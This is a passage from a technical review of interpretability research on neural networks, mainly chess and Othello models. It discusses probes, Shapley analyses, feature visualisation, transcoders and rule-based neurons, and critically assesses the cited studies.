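Florescu and England (2024), in *Constrained Neural Networks for Interpretable Heuristic Creation to Optimise Computer Algebra Systems*, began with Brown's heuristic, which mathematical software can use to choose an order for the variables in a system of polynomials. One method for solving these systems processes the variables one at a time, and their order can greatly affect how long the calculation takes, but not whether the answer is correct. Brown's heuristic ranks the variables by the highest power of each variable. It breaks ties by the highest total power in any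 term that contains the variable, and any remaining ties by the number of terms that contain it.

A network can apply these rules exactly by treating the three numbers as digits. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the numbers for a variable and w is larger than any of them by more than 1, its score is

score = F₁w² + F₂w + F₃

For x³y + y² + z, the three numbers are 3, 4 and 1 for x; 2, 4 and 2 for y; and 1, 1 and 1 for z. With w = 30, the scores are 2,821, 1,922 and 931. A second layer has one output for each of the six possible orders, and gives the highest value to the order that matches the ranking of the scores.

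Florescu and England then looked for a better heuristic of the same size. They tried 19,656 sets of three features on random polynomials and kept the fastest, which shared no feature with Brown's heuristic. On a collection of real problems, it reduced total computing time from 10,580 seconds to 10,181. Training the weights briefly, starting from those of Brown's heuristic, reduced the time to 9,908 seconds, about 6% below the original. The training changed the weights only slightly, but enough to break ties that the network had previously settled at random.

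The gain is modest, and a person can still read the resulting rule, though it is no longer Brown's. The last part of the gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same real problems to monitor training and to report the result. They measured time rather than how often the network chose the best order. They also did not compare the network with a larger, unconstrained one, so it is unknown how much performance was lost by keeping it readable.

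Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, used a similar idea on a larger scale, to classify images of textures. They started from the scattering transform, a fixed procedure that applies filters for stripes of different widths and directions, takes the strength of each response, repeats this on the results, and averages over the image. Their network computes exactly this before training. To keep it close to the procedure, they added a penalty to the loss:

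penalty = λ × (distance of the weights from their starting values)²

They also proved that, under a stability condition, the gap between training and test performance is at most proportional to R/√M, where R is the distance the weights may move and M is the number of training images. If the weights may move twice as far, the same guarantee therefore requires about four times as many images.

Zhang and colleagues tested the network on four image collections. When training images were very scarce, it was more accurate than the same network with random starting weights, the fixed scattering transform, and another trainable network based on scattering. With more data, it remained best or competitive on three collections, but the other scattering network overtook it on the fourth, whose images looked least like textures. Pulling the weights back towards the scattering transform also gave better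 accuracy than pulling them towards zero or leaving them unrestricted.

Even if training is limited to small changes in the weights, the network can depart from the original algorithm. In Florescu and England's network, a small change in weights altered the decisions on ties. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained filters still looked like the original ones, but the original procedure handles each colour channel separately, and training allowed the network to combine them.

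## Which of the teacher's concepts can probes find?

A hand-written chess evaluation gives researchers a list of concepts, such as material, mobility and king safety, to look for in a network. They look for each one with a *probe*, a small model trained on the network's activations.

The 432-parameter AlgZoo network is a convenient example, because two of its neurons add up to the largest number so far. Someone who did not know this could discover it as follows:

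1. Choose a concept and write a program that computes its true value for any input. Here the concept is the running maximum.
2. Run the network on many inputs and record the activation vector h for each.
3. Fit a linear model, prediction = w·h + b, by choosing the weights w and the constant b that make the squared errors as small as possible.
4. Test the model on new inputs.
5. Fit and test the same kind of model on the raw input, for comparison.

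The fitted weights would be close to 1 for neurons 2 and 4 and close to 0 for the other 14. For a numerical concept, the usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always answering with the average. For a yes-or-no concept, researchers usually report accuracy, and guessing gives 50% if both answers are equally common.

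The fifth step matters because a linear probe can calculate some concepts directly from the input. It can calculate material from the raw chessboard by adding nine for each queen, five for each rook and so on. Finding material in a network's first layer therefore shows only that the layer has preserved that information. King safety depends on how pieces combine, so a linear probe on the board predicts it poorly. If a linear probe on the activations predicts it well, the network has probably computed part of king safety.

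### What a successful probe shows

The probe also learns, and it may do work that its user credits to the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the *control task*. They studied language models and gave each word in the vocabulary a random label. The network can't have learned labels that somebody made up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. In chess, one could toss a coin for every pair of squares that the two kings can occupy. The comparison gives a measure called selectivity:

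selectivity = accuracy on the real concept − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 90% on a concept is poor evidence about the network if it also scores 85% on random labels. Scores of 80% and 55% would be better evidence because the gap is larger.

Linear probes are popular partly because they can't memorise much, at least when there are far more examples than weights. But they miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), reviews studies that disagree about whether simple or complex probes are better. The choice depends partly on what the probe is meant to test. A complex probe is better for testing whether the information is there at all, and a linear one for testing whether the next layer could easily read it.

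A selective probe can still find a concept that the network never uses. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the next layer reads only their sum. A probe can perfectly recover a concept stored as the difference between them. If the activations are 3 and 1, the probe reads 2 and the next layer reads 4. If researchers change the activations to 2 and 2, the probe reads 0, but the next layer still reads 4, so the network gives the same answer. To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations that encode it and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

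### Stockfish's network and the formula it displaced

Stockfish 14.1 (2021) contained both a neural network and the hand-written formula that the network had largely replaced. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) ran both on the same 100,000 positions, without any search.

The formula adds up 13 concept scores. "Material" is the value of the pieces, adjusted somewhat for where they stand. "Imbalance" adds points for certain combinations, such as a pair of bishops, and "winnable" reduces the score in endings that are hard to win. "King safety" depends on weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the opponent's attacking pieces.

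Pálsson and Björnsson first tried to predict the network's output from the 13 scores, without using its activations. The best linear combination of the scores explained less than half of the variance. They then used *Shapley values* to estimate how much each concept contributed. A concept's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the concepts can be added.

For example, suppose material alone explains 50% of the variance, king safety alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 60%. Material adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. King safety adds 0.30 and 0.10 in the same two cases, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, the R² of the full mix.

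These are the results for the seven largest contributions to the network's evaluation:

| Concept | Hand-written formula | Network | Share of the network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55% |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25% |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7% |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5% |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 3% |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 1% |

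The 13 values for the formula add up to 1.00, as expected, because the concepts explain the formula completely. The network's values add up to 0.75, which is inconsistent with the finding that the mix explains less than half of the network's variance. Pálsson and Björnsson do not explain this discrepancy. By either figure, the 13 concepts leave a good deal of the network's evaluation unexplained.

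Because the network's total is lower, material still makes up 55% of it, close to the 57% in the formula. The table therefore gives little support to Pálsson and Björnsson's conclusion that the network puts less weight on material. A separate fit to piece counts supports the conclusion slightly better, because the network valued the other pieces a little less, relative to a pawn, than the formula did. The drop is much clearer for king safety, whose share falls from 8.6% in the formula to 2.5% in the network.

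That could mean that the network's evaluation leaves out danger to the king, or that it measures the danger differently. To find out, Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly better. The formula often overrated immediate chances to attack a king with a rook or queen, and the network's evaluations of these attacks were more realistic. The network also recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the formula can't detect without a search. The network seems to have its own measure of king safety, but because the positions were chosen for disagreement, they can't show how often that measure is better.

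Probing the network's activations gave similar results. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted linear probes to the raw input and to the activations after the first layer, but no deeper, because the network then sends each position through one of eight separate stacks of layers, depending on how many pieces are left. All the concepts they probed were easier to read after the first layer than from the raw input. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for "space", a measure of safe squares in the centre, hardly changed. Material was the easiest to read, and threats and king safety were the hardest.

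They take the gains as a sign that the network learns to represent these concepts, but part of the gain may come from giving the probe fewer inputs. The raw input has a separate slot for each combination of king square, piece and piece square, more than 20,000 in all, and 100,000 positions may be too few to set that many weights well. The first layer condenses the input into about 2,000 numbers, which makes a probe easier to fit even if the layer has computed nothing new about chess.

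When they probed positions separately by piece count, "winnable" and "passed pawns" were easier to read with fewer pieces on the board. This makes sense because both concepts matter most in the endgame. The king-safety score was low in most phases, but somewhat higher when there were many pieces and near the end.

### What the network's labels contained

The history of the training data shows that the formula was not the network's teacher in any simple sense, so it would be misleading to conclude that the network was taught the formula and learned something else.

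Stockfish's first network, in 2020, learned from the results of searches. Version 14's network learned from billions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated and billions that Leela had evaluated. Leela's networks learn from games that Leela plays against itself, so its evaluations do not come from Stockfish's formula. Leela Chess Zero welcomed this use of its data, which it publishes under an open licence, in *The importance of open data* (2021).

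Version 14.1 has a newer network, whose input format dates from August 2021, when the developers trained a redesigned network on two datasets in turn, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021). The network in 14.1 probably descends from that redesigned one. The first dataset's file name suggests that its labels came from searches nine half-moves deep, and the second dataset may include Leela's evaluations.

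Labels also did not determine all of the weights. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210906-1208* (2021) describes how developers adjusted several hundred of a network's parameters after training. They made small random changes, played games with the altered versions, and moved the parameters in the direction that won more often.

This history changes what the mismatch means. The formula misjudges a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate, but a search finds the mate, so the position is labeled as winning. A network that copied its labels perfectly would give a different evaluation from the formula's and would seem to have discovered the tactic on its own. Pálsson and Björnsson were impressed that the network could detect forks and promotions without searching. That is an achievement, but the labels it was trained on already accounted for these tactics.

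Using Leela's evaluations would widen the gap further. Even Stockfish's own labels may have depended little on the formula by 2021, because its searches could already use an earlier network. So the finding that the 13 concepts explain less than half of the variance measures how much the network differs from the formula, but gives little evidence of how well it imitates its actual teacher.

One could separate the two by fitting the same 13 concepts to the training labels. If the concepts explained about as much of the labels as they do of the network's output, most of the gap would already be present in the labels. Pálsson and Björnsson did not run this test. A linear mix can also fail when the concepts are right but the network combines them nonlinearly. For example, a network might give an exposed king a lot of weight when the opponent has a queen and almost none when the queens are gone.

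Stockfish removed the formula in version 16.1, so nobody can repeat the comparison inside a current version. A later release added threats to the network's inputs. It would be even more important to compare a probe for threats on that network with the raw input, because the network no longer has to compute all the information about threats.

### The same concepts without a human teacher

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess entirely from games against itself, without a hand-written evaluation. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human concepts in its network. They probed every block of the network at many points in training for concepts that included those in Stockfish's formula. Linear probes predicted many of the concepts more accurately from the activations than from the input.

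McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from sets of concepts. Early in training, material contributed most to the prediction, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. A second training run followed much the same pattern. The match with human concepts was usually incomplete, and McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

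Probes find material and king safety in AlphaZero's network, which had no human teacher, so finding them in Stockfish's network is not evidence that it copied them from a formula. The network may have learned them because they help to predict who wins. Better evidence of copying would be something peculiar to the teacher, such as a characteristic mistake. Stockfish's formula overestimates the danger of rook and queen attacks on the king, and the network does not seem to make the same mistake.

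### Is a readable concept an important one?

In chess, researchers can test whether a probe's accuracy reflects how much a concept matters to the network, because they can measure the concept's importance by playing games.

Pálsson trained six restricted versions of Stockfish's network, each without any positions that contained a particular concept, such as only one side having a pair of bishops. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data, and Pálsson used the loss in Elo to measure the concept's importance. The network that never saw one side with a queen advantage was 31.6 Elo points weaker. The loss was 21.7 points for a bishop-pair advantage, 11.7 for a rook-pair advantage, 10.0 for a knight-pair advantage, and 6.7 for bishops on opposite colours. Pálsson chose the sixth concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, to be irrelevant,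 and its loss of 1.8 points was within the margin of error.

Pálsson then probed the unrestricted network for all six concepts. The correlation between probe accuracy and importance was 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a probe that was a small neural network. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, but the bishop pair was about twice as important.

Even "moderate correlation" may be too strong a description. With only six concepts, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.69, positive or negative, about one time in eight.

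Pálsson got better results from a more demanding comparison, which measured how much a concept's readability dropped when the network had never trained on it. Readability dropped clearly for the queen and bishop-pair advantages and changed little for the less important concepts. The size of the drop correlated with the concept's importance at 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for the neural one. If a concept is just as readable in a network that never trained on it, its readability is probably a by-product of the input or of other things the network learned. Comparing the network with an untrained one, which some researchers recommend, did not help.

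The method requires training a new network for each concept. It can also remove more than intended, since positions with a bishop pair may share other features. Pálsson checked for this by estimating piece values. The network trained without examples of a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, as expected.

Another of Pálsson's experiments shows that a linear probe can also mislead in the opposite direction, by scoring worse as a network comes to represent a concept better. An *autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. This one compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuilt it, with 99.7% accuracy by the end of training. The 32 numbers must therefore have contained nearly everything about the board, including whether White had a queen. Yet as the reconstructions improved during training, the linear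 probe for White's queen got worse at the narrow layer, while the neural probe got better.

### Six strategic concepts in the ChessBench student

The largest ChessBench network fits the idea of a student more closely, since Stockfish 16 produced all its labels. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed this 270-million-parameter model for six strategic concepts. One was the *knight outpost*, a strong square deep in enemy territory from which pawns can't easily drive the knight away.

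The positions came from a collection of 1,500 that experts had labelled by theme. Lomasov and colleagues also assembled 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, the variant with a shuffled starting rank. They used three kinds of probe. The first, a "concept vector", looks for a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it, using as few neurons as possible. The second is logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no questions. Both read only the activations at the token from which the network produces its judgement of a move. The third is a small neural network that reads all 79 tokens.

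The table shows the accuracy of the first two probes after training on standard chess:

| Concept | Concept vector, standard chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing a/b/c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing f/g/h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
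| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Across all three probes, the 18 falls on Chess960 range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Only four exceed ten points, although the abstract describes a fall of 10–20%.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. Accuracy did fall on Chess960 for every concept and every probe. But the probes also learned from standard positions, so the probes themselves may have failed to transfer. For example, a probe for knight outposts could rely on pawn formations that often accompany outposts in ordinary openings. It would then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well in both kinds of game.

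Training new probes on Chess960 positions alone should help to settle this, and these probes often did no better. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that such positions are harder for the network to parse. However, the new probes had fewer than 240 training examples and 1,024 activations per token, so they could easily have fitted chance patterns in the sample. The test results are also imprecise. An accuracy of 75% on 80 positions, half with the concept and half without, has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way.

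Other evidence also suggests that chess networks are weaker when their training data lacks Chess960 positions. When Stockfish's developers added such positions to the training data for version 15.1, the engine's largest gains came in the shuffled variants, with up to 50 Elo where the two sides start from different arrangements. This supports the idea that an evaluation learned from ordinary chess transfers imperfectly, but not the stronger claim that the network has only memorised patterns.

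#### Do the deeper layers become "alien"?

Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. The linear probes' accuracy was usually 70–85% in layers 2 and 5, but typically 50–65% by layer 15, not far above guessing. They describe this as a drift from human-like to "alien" thinking, and argue that the representations useful for winning games diverge from those that match human concepts.

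A simpler explanation is that the information is no longer linearly readable where the probes look. Near the end of the network, the token they read has to hold a judgement of the move, but not necessarily the reasons for it, just as you can't tell from a total of 5 whether it came from 3 + 2 or 4 + 1. A program that followed Stockfish's hand-written formula exactly would show the same pattern, because its king-safety score would be easy to read before the final addition and hard to recover afterwards. The pattern alone is therefore not evidence that the network's reasoning is alien.

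The third probe reads every token and its accuracy also declined with depth, but this is weak evidence that the concepts are missing from the deep layers. The probe did badly everywhere, scoring 57–67% on standard chess, where the concept vectors reached 77–86%. It could have matched the logistic regression by ignoring every token except the one the regression used, so its lower score reflects a problem with fitting the probe, probably too few examples.

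Pálsson's autoencoder also counts against the stronger reading, because its linear score for White's queen fell while the information remained. That network was much smaller and had a different task, so the result may not carry over to the ChessBench student. Still, such a decline alone doesn't show whether a concept has disappeared or changed form.

The high scores in the early layers need a similar check. Lomasov and colleagues report no probe on the raw board and no control task, so it is unclear how much of the 70–85% reflects concepts the network computed. Early layers are close to the input, and a probe may be able to guess "knight outpost" fairly well from where the knights and pawns stand.

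Larger datasets would make these explanations easier to separate. The Chess960 dataset has only 240 positions because experts labelled them by hand. Pálsson and Björnsson easily got 100,000 labelled positions because Stockfish's code calculates its concepts automatically. A program could also label knight outposts and open files, which would give enough examples to train stronger probes on all the tokens and run control tasks at every layer. If those probes still failed in layer 15, there would be much stronger evidence that the network discards these concepts.

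## What rules become visible in single neurons and features?

A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. Researchers who use visualisation start from the network itself.

### Pictures of first-layer weights

Weights are easiest to read in the first layer, because each one belongs to an input with a known meaning. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (Goucher, 2021) describes this layer in an early version of Stockfish's network. Each input is a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f5". There are 64 king squares, ten types of non-king piece, and 64 squares for that piece, so each neuron has 40,960 weights. In any position, the neuron adds up a constant and at most 30 of these weights, one for each non-king piece on the board.

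A program can draw these weights as a set of chessboards, one for each type of piece. Each square of a board holds a miniature board, where each of the 64 pixels is a possible square for the king, coloured by the weight. If the king's position doesn't affect the weight of a knight on f5, the miniature board there is one even colour. If the knight matters only when the king is close, a patch stands out around f5. *Visualizing Weights* uses the term "small multiple" for a set of pictures like this, which shows one neuron's weights to several inputs. The early network's 256 neurons fill 2,560 boards, and a later version of Stockfish has 3,072 neurons, according to its source file *nnue architecture*.

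Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, examines a smaller network of the same kind, trained on the search scores used in the first training stage of Stockfish 16.1's main network. Each input is a piece on a square, so each neuron's 768 weights can be shown on 12 chessboards, one for each type of piece on each side. In most first-layer neurons, the weights formed patterns that match how pieces move. On one neuron's rook board, a square stands out along with its file and rank. Other neurons show diagonals or knight's jumps.

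Such a neuron can work as a rough rule. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.4 to a rook on any square of the d-file or the fourth rank other than d4, and its constant is −0.5. A single rook on d1 gives a sum of −0.1, which the network sets to zero. Rooks on d1 and a4 give 0.3, so the neuron responds when two rooks share a file or rank with d4. But the sum doesn't show whether another piece stands in between. A pawn on d2 blocks the rook on d1, and the neuron can account for that only with a negative weight for pawns on d2, which also lowers the sum when there is no rook on d1.

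Lombardo gave the network extra inputs for whole lines, such as "a white rook on the fourth rank". The error on new positions fell by only 2%, and the engine became 59 Elo points weaker because the extra inputs slowed it down. Lombardo suspects the network already extracts what it needs from the plain squares. That fits the pictures, but the error would also have barely changed if lines mattered little to the evaluation. Removing the patterned neurons would be a better test.

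A neuron's effect on the evaluation is harder to recognise. In August 2024 the programmer Shawn posted *Visualization of a NNUE*, which included pictures of the bishop weights of 1,024 neurons. In one version, Shawn reversed the colours for neurons with negative output weights, so that the colours showed what was good for the player to move. This works if a neuron feeds straight into the output, but in Stockfish's network more layers follow, and the same neuron can raise the evaluation in one position and lower it in another. Shawn had also written a display for individual positions, but removed it because of "underwhelming results".

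### Top examples and their trap

The weights of a deeper neuron connect it to other neurons, so they can't be drawn on a board. Instead, researchers usually run the network on many inputs, display the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common.

Labeling a neuron from its top examples can mislead even when we know the neuron's rule. In the 432-parameter AlgZoo network, neuron 4 outputs the amount by which the newest number exceeds the largest one before it. It outputs 0.2 when 0.7 follows 0.5, and 0 when 2.5 follows 2.7. But in a big collection of random lists, nearly all its top examples would have a number above 3 arriving after small ones, so "very large number" would seem a good label.

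The choice of inputs also affects what a neuron appears to represent. Bolukbasi and co-authors reported in 2021 that the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, suggested different concepts depending on which collection of text they came from.

To avoid the trap, one can write the label as an exact rule and test it on ordinary inputs, including those that activate the neuron weakly or not at all. Two numbers then describe the fit:

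precision = cases where the neuron is active and the rule holds / all cases where the neuron is active

recall = cases where the neuron is active and the rule holds / all cases where the rule holds

The rule "number above 3" would have very low precision for neuron 4, since most new records are smaller than that.

### Splitting mixed activations

Many neurons can't be labeled with a single feature, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature a direction in activation space, so every neuron contributes to several features. Researchers call this *superposition*.

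A *sparse dictionary* is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a long list of directions, which a training program chooses so that a few at a time add up to almost any activation vector the network produces. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the dictionary lists the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (2, 2) could come from the first two directions together or from the third alone. The dictionary favours the third, because that takes only one feature. This choice assumes that few features are present at once, and it is wrong if the network was representing two separate things.

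A *transcoder* applies the same idea to what a layer does. It takes the layer's input x and tries to predict the layer's output:

z = the K largest entries of (W₁x + b₁), with all the others set to zero

predicted output = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. W₁ contains the pattern each feature responds to, and W₂ contains what the feature adds to the output. A few readable features can then replace a layer of mixed neurons, as long as the prediction is accurate.

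### Chess features in Leela's network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this for a whole chess network. They studied BT4, from the Leela Chess Zero project, focusing on the part that proposes moves. Like Leela's other networks, BT4 learned from self-play rather than from Stockfish, so nobody wrote down the chess knowledge it absorbed. Without any search, it solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles, and won all five games against a player rated over 2100.

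BT4 has 15 layers and keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Lin and colleagues fitted a transcoder to the neurons of every layer and a similar replacement to the attention heads. Each attention feature carries a single number from some squares to others, so one can show which squares its information came from. Every replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square. The replacements account for more than 60% of the variance in every layer, but in the worst layers they miss a substantial part of it.

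Three chess players, rated over 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features and ordinary neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. Lin and colleagues hid the source squares of the attention features to keep the comparison blind. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The players also found the features more complex than the neurons. The gap in consistency is large, but the scores measure how much a set of examples seems to have in common, and top examples can distort that impression.

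So Lin and colleagues also wrote chess rules for 21 features and counted how often each rule matched. These are some of the results:

| Rule for the squares where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's knight is there | 100% | 100% |
| A pawn can capture an opposing piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| One's own bishop can move there | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| It has the same colour as one's own king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
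| The opponent's queen threatens to give mate there | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| One's own queen or rook can give check there | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The network's preferred move starts there | 88.0% | 1.7% |

A feature counted as active if it reached at least 10% of its maximum, so the test includes fairly weak activations. A precision score means little unless we know how common the pattern is. Half of all squares have the king's colour, so a randomly active feature would score 50% on that rule. Very few squares are the target of a mate threat, so the 67% precision on that rule is in some ways the more impressive result.

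Low recall usually means that the rule omits a condition the feature depends on. Lin and colleagues think that the network often splits a concept into narrower features than their rules describe. The feature in the last row is active on fewer than 2% of the squares where preferred moves start, so it must depend on some further condition that nobody has identified. A feature's label can also go beyond what was tested. Lin and colleagues describe the feature in the second-to-last row as a checkmate target, but the rule they tested requires only a check.

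Lin and colleagues chose the 21 features from about 490,000 because they could interpret them. The table is good evidence that BT4 has features close to human chess concepts, but it doesn't show how many of the other features are.

### One traced decision

Lin and colleagues also used the features to trace how BT4 chose a move in a position where White can checkmate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave the highest probability, 35.8%, to a pawn capture on g7, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

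To find the features behind each move, they removed the active features one at a time and measured

effect = probability of the move without the feature − probability with it

They kept the 200 features with the largest effects on a move, then used the same method to measure how much each one affected later features. The result is a diagram of which features influence which, leading up to the move.

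Three attention features in different layers carry information from d3 to h7 that the bishop controls h7. Cutting these connections lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%, so the network uses the information but probably also gets it in other ways. When Lin and colleagues subtracted twice each feature's contribution, the probability fell to 0.7%. This is weaker evidence, because the subtraction does more than remove the information and may put the network in a state that never arises in play.

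Black has a rook on f7, but a knight on g7 blocks its path to h7. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook covers along its rank, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off. This is the most convincing step, because the edit changed one piece of information about the board and the network's choice of move changed as a chess player would expect.

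Their explanation of why BT4 did not give the mating move a higher probability is less secure. White's pawn on g2 protects the queen on h3. Removing the feature for this pawn raised the probability of the mating move by 62 percentage points to 90.6%, almost the same as taking the pawn off the board. Lin and colleagues infer that the pawn makes White's position look safe, so the network gives too much weight to defense and misses a forced win. They tested two steps in this explanation. Suppressing a feature for queen exchanges raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 points, and making g7 look exposed to a rook lowered the probability of the pawn capture by about three. The g2 pawn clearly has a large effect, but these two steps account for little of it.

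### One general rule or many local ones?

Features such as "a bishop can move there" each cover a small part of chess. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves in many positions, and the two sets overlapped by 7% on average. Chance would give 0.17%, so the moves share some of their computation, but most of it is separate. General rules could still produce this separation, because BT4 applies the same neuron weights at every square, so a feature for bishop moves can work anywhere on the board.

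Othello-GPT is a better place to look for local rules, because researchers know exactly what it has to compute. In the board game Othello, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. The discs in between then change colour. The teacher is a program that plays random legal moves. The student, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, receives only the list of moves so far and learns to predict which moves are legal next.

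*Emergent World Representations* introduced this network and reported that its activations contain the state of the board, in a form that seemed too complicated for linear probes. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" made errors on more than 20% of squares. Other researchers later labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes for these labels were right more than 99% of the time from the middle layers onwards.

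In 2024, researchers published an interim analysis of how the network computes the board state and then the legal moves. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note from the same project, describes one neuron in detail. If the last disc landed on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". An earlier neuron inhibits it when B4 is empty. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may still belong to the player to move, and later layers then have to correct it.

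For legal moves, the team listed the 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, and checked which neurons detect them. They scored each neuron by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The team found 610 neurons that each detect, with an F1 above 0.99, a group of patterns that make one particular square legal. Neurons in three of the later layers covered 75% of all the patterns at that threshold and 91% at a threshold of 0.9. Removing such a neuron from the middle layers reduced the probability of its square by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other squares. Removing one from the last layer raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons make moves less likely. The team suggests that this helps to even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

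The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT is a "bag of independent heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

Othello-GPT's design makes a compact algorithm difficult. A programmer would update a board after every move, which takes a loop of up to 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Approximate rules that apply to many moves at once avoid the loop. Unlike BT4, Othello-GPT also has no separate vector for each square, so it needs separate weights to check the same pattern in different places. Its rules may therefore be local because of how it receives the game, rather than because training failed to produce a general rule.

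### Later tests of the Othello rules

Singh and colleagues extended the analysis to every neuron by fitting each one with a *decision tree*, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board that ends in a predicted activation. The paths to high activations form a readable rule, such as "C0 is blank and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", or a list of alternative rules. In layer 5, where the fit was among the best, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The others may depend on longer conditions, smoothly varying quantities, or combinations of neurons.

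They then tested whether the network uses these rules. Its predictions stayed accurate when they replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, but became much worse when they removed those neurons. They also chose two lines that could each make the same square legal and removed the neurons for one of them. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made it legal, compared with 8% of positions where only the other line did. The neurons do what their rules describe, but in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways to recognise it.

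The evidence is weaker for the rules that turn discs over. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, matched neurons to rules such as "one disc changes colour diagonally, ending at C2". For each move, the experiment left unchanged only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed the rest of the layer at their average activations. If the rules were right, the network should still have turned over the correct discs. It did no better than with every neuron fixed, except in later layers, where many neurons matched a rule and so were left unchanged. According to the write-up, this is mild evidence against the 2024 account, but the experiment covered one family of rules and its code may contain a bug.

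The same project suggests that attention helps track each disc's colour by copying it from earlier moves and giving more weight to moves that turned the disc over. This description correctly predicted the colours after the attention step 82% of the time. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also found attention combining an earlier board with the latest changes, but it traced this only for particular positions and claims "no universal understanding of Othello-GPT".

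The two later tests do not contradict each other, since Singh and colleagues had their best results on legal moves, in layers 5 and 6. Local rules are well supported there, but nobody has an equally good account of how the network tracks the board. The network's rare illegal moves could provide another test, because if it relies on a collection of local rules, its mistakes should occur in positions that those rules cover badly.

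### Arithmetic in language models

Language models also seem to do arithmetic piecemeal. They learned from huge collections of text containing sums, prices, dates and explanations of how to add, so they have no single teacher whose method we could compare with theirs.

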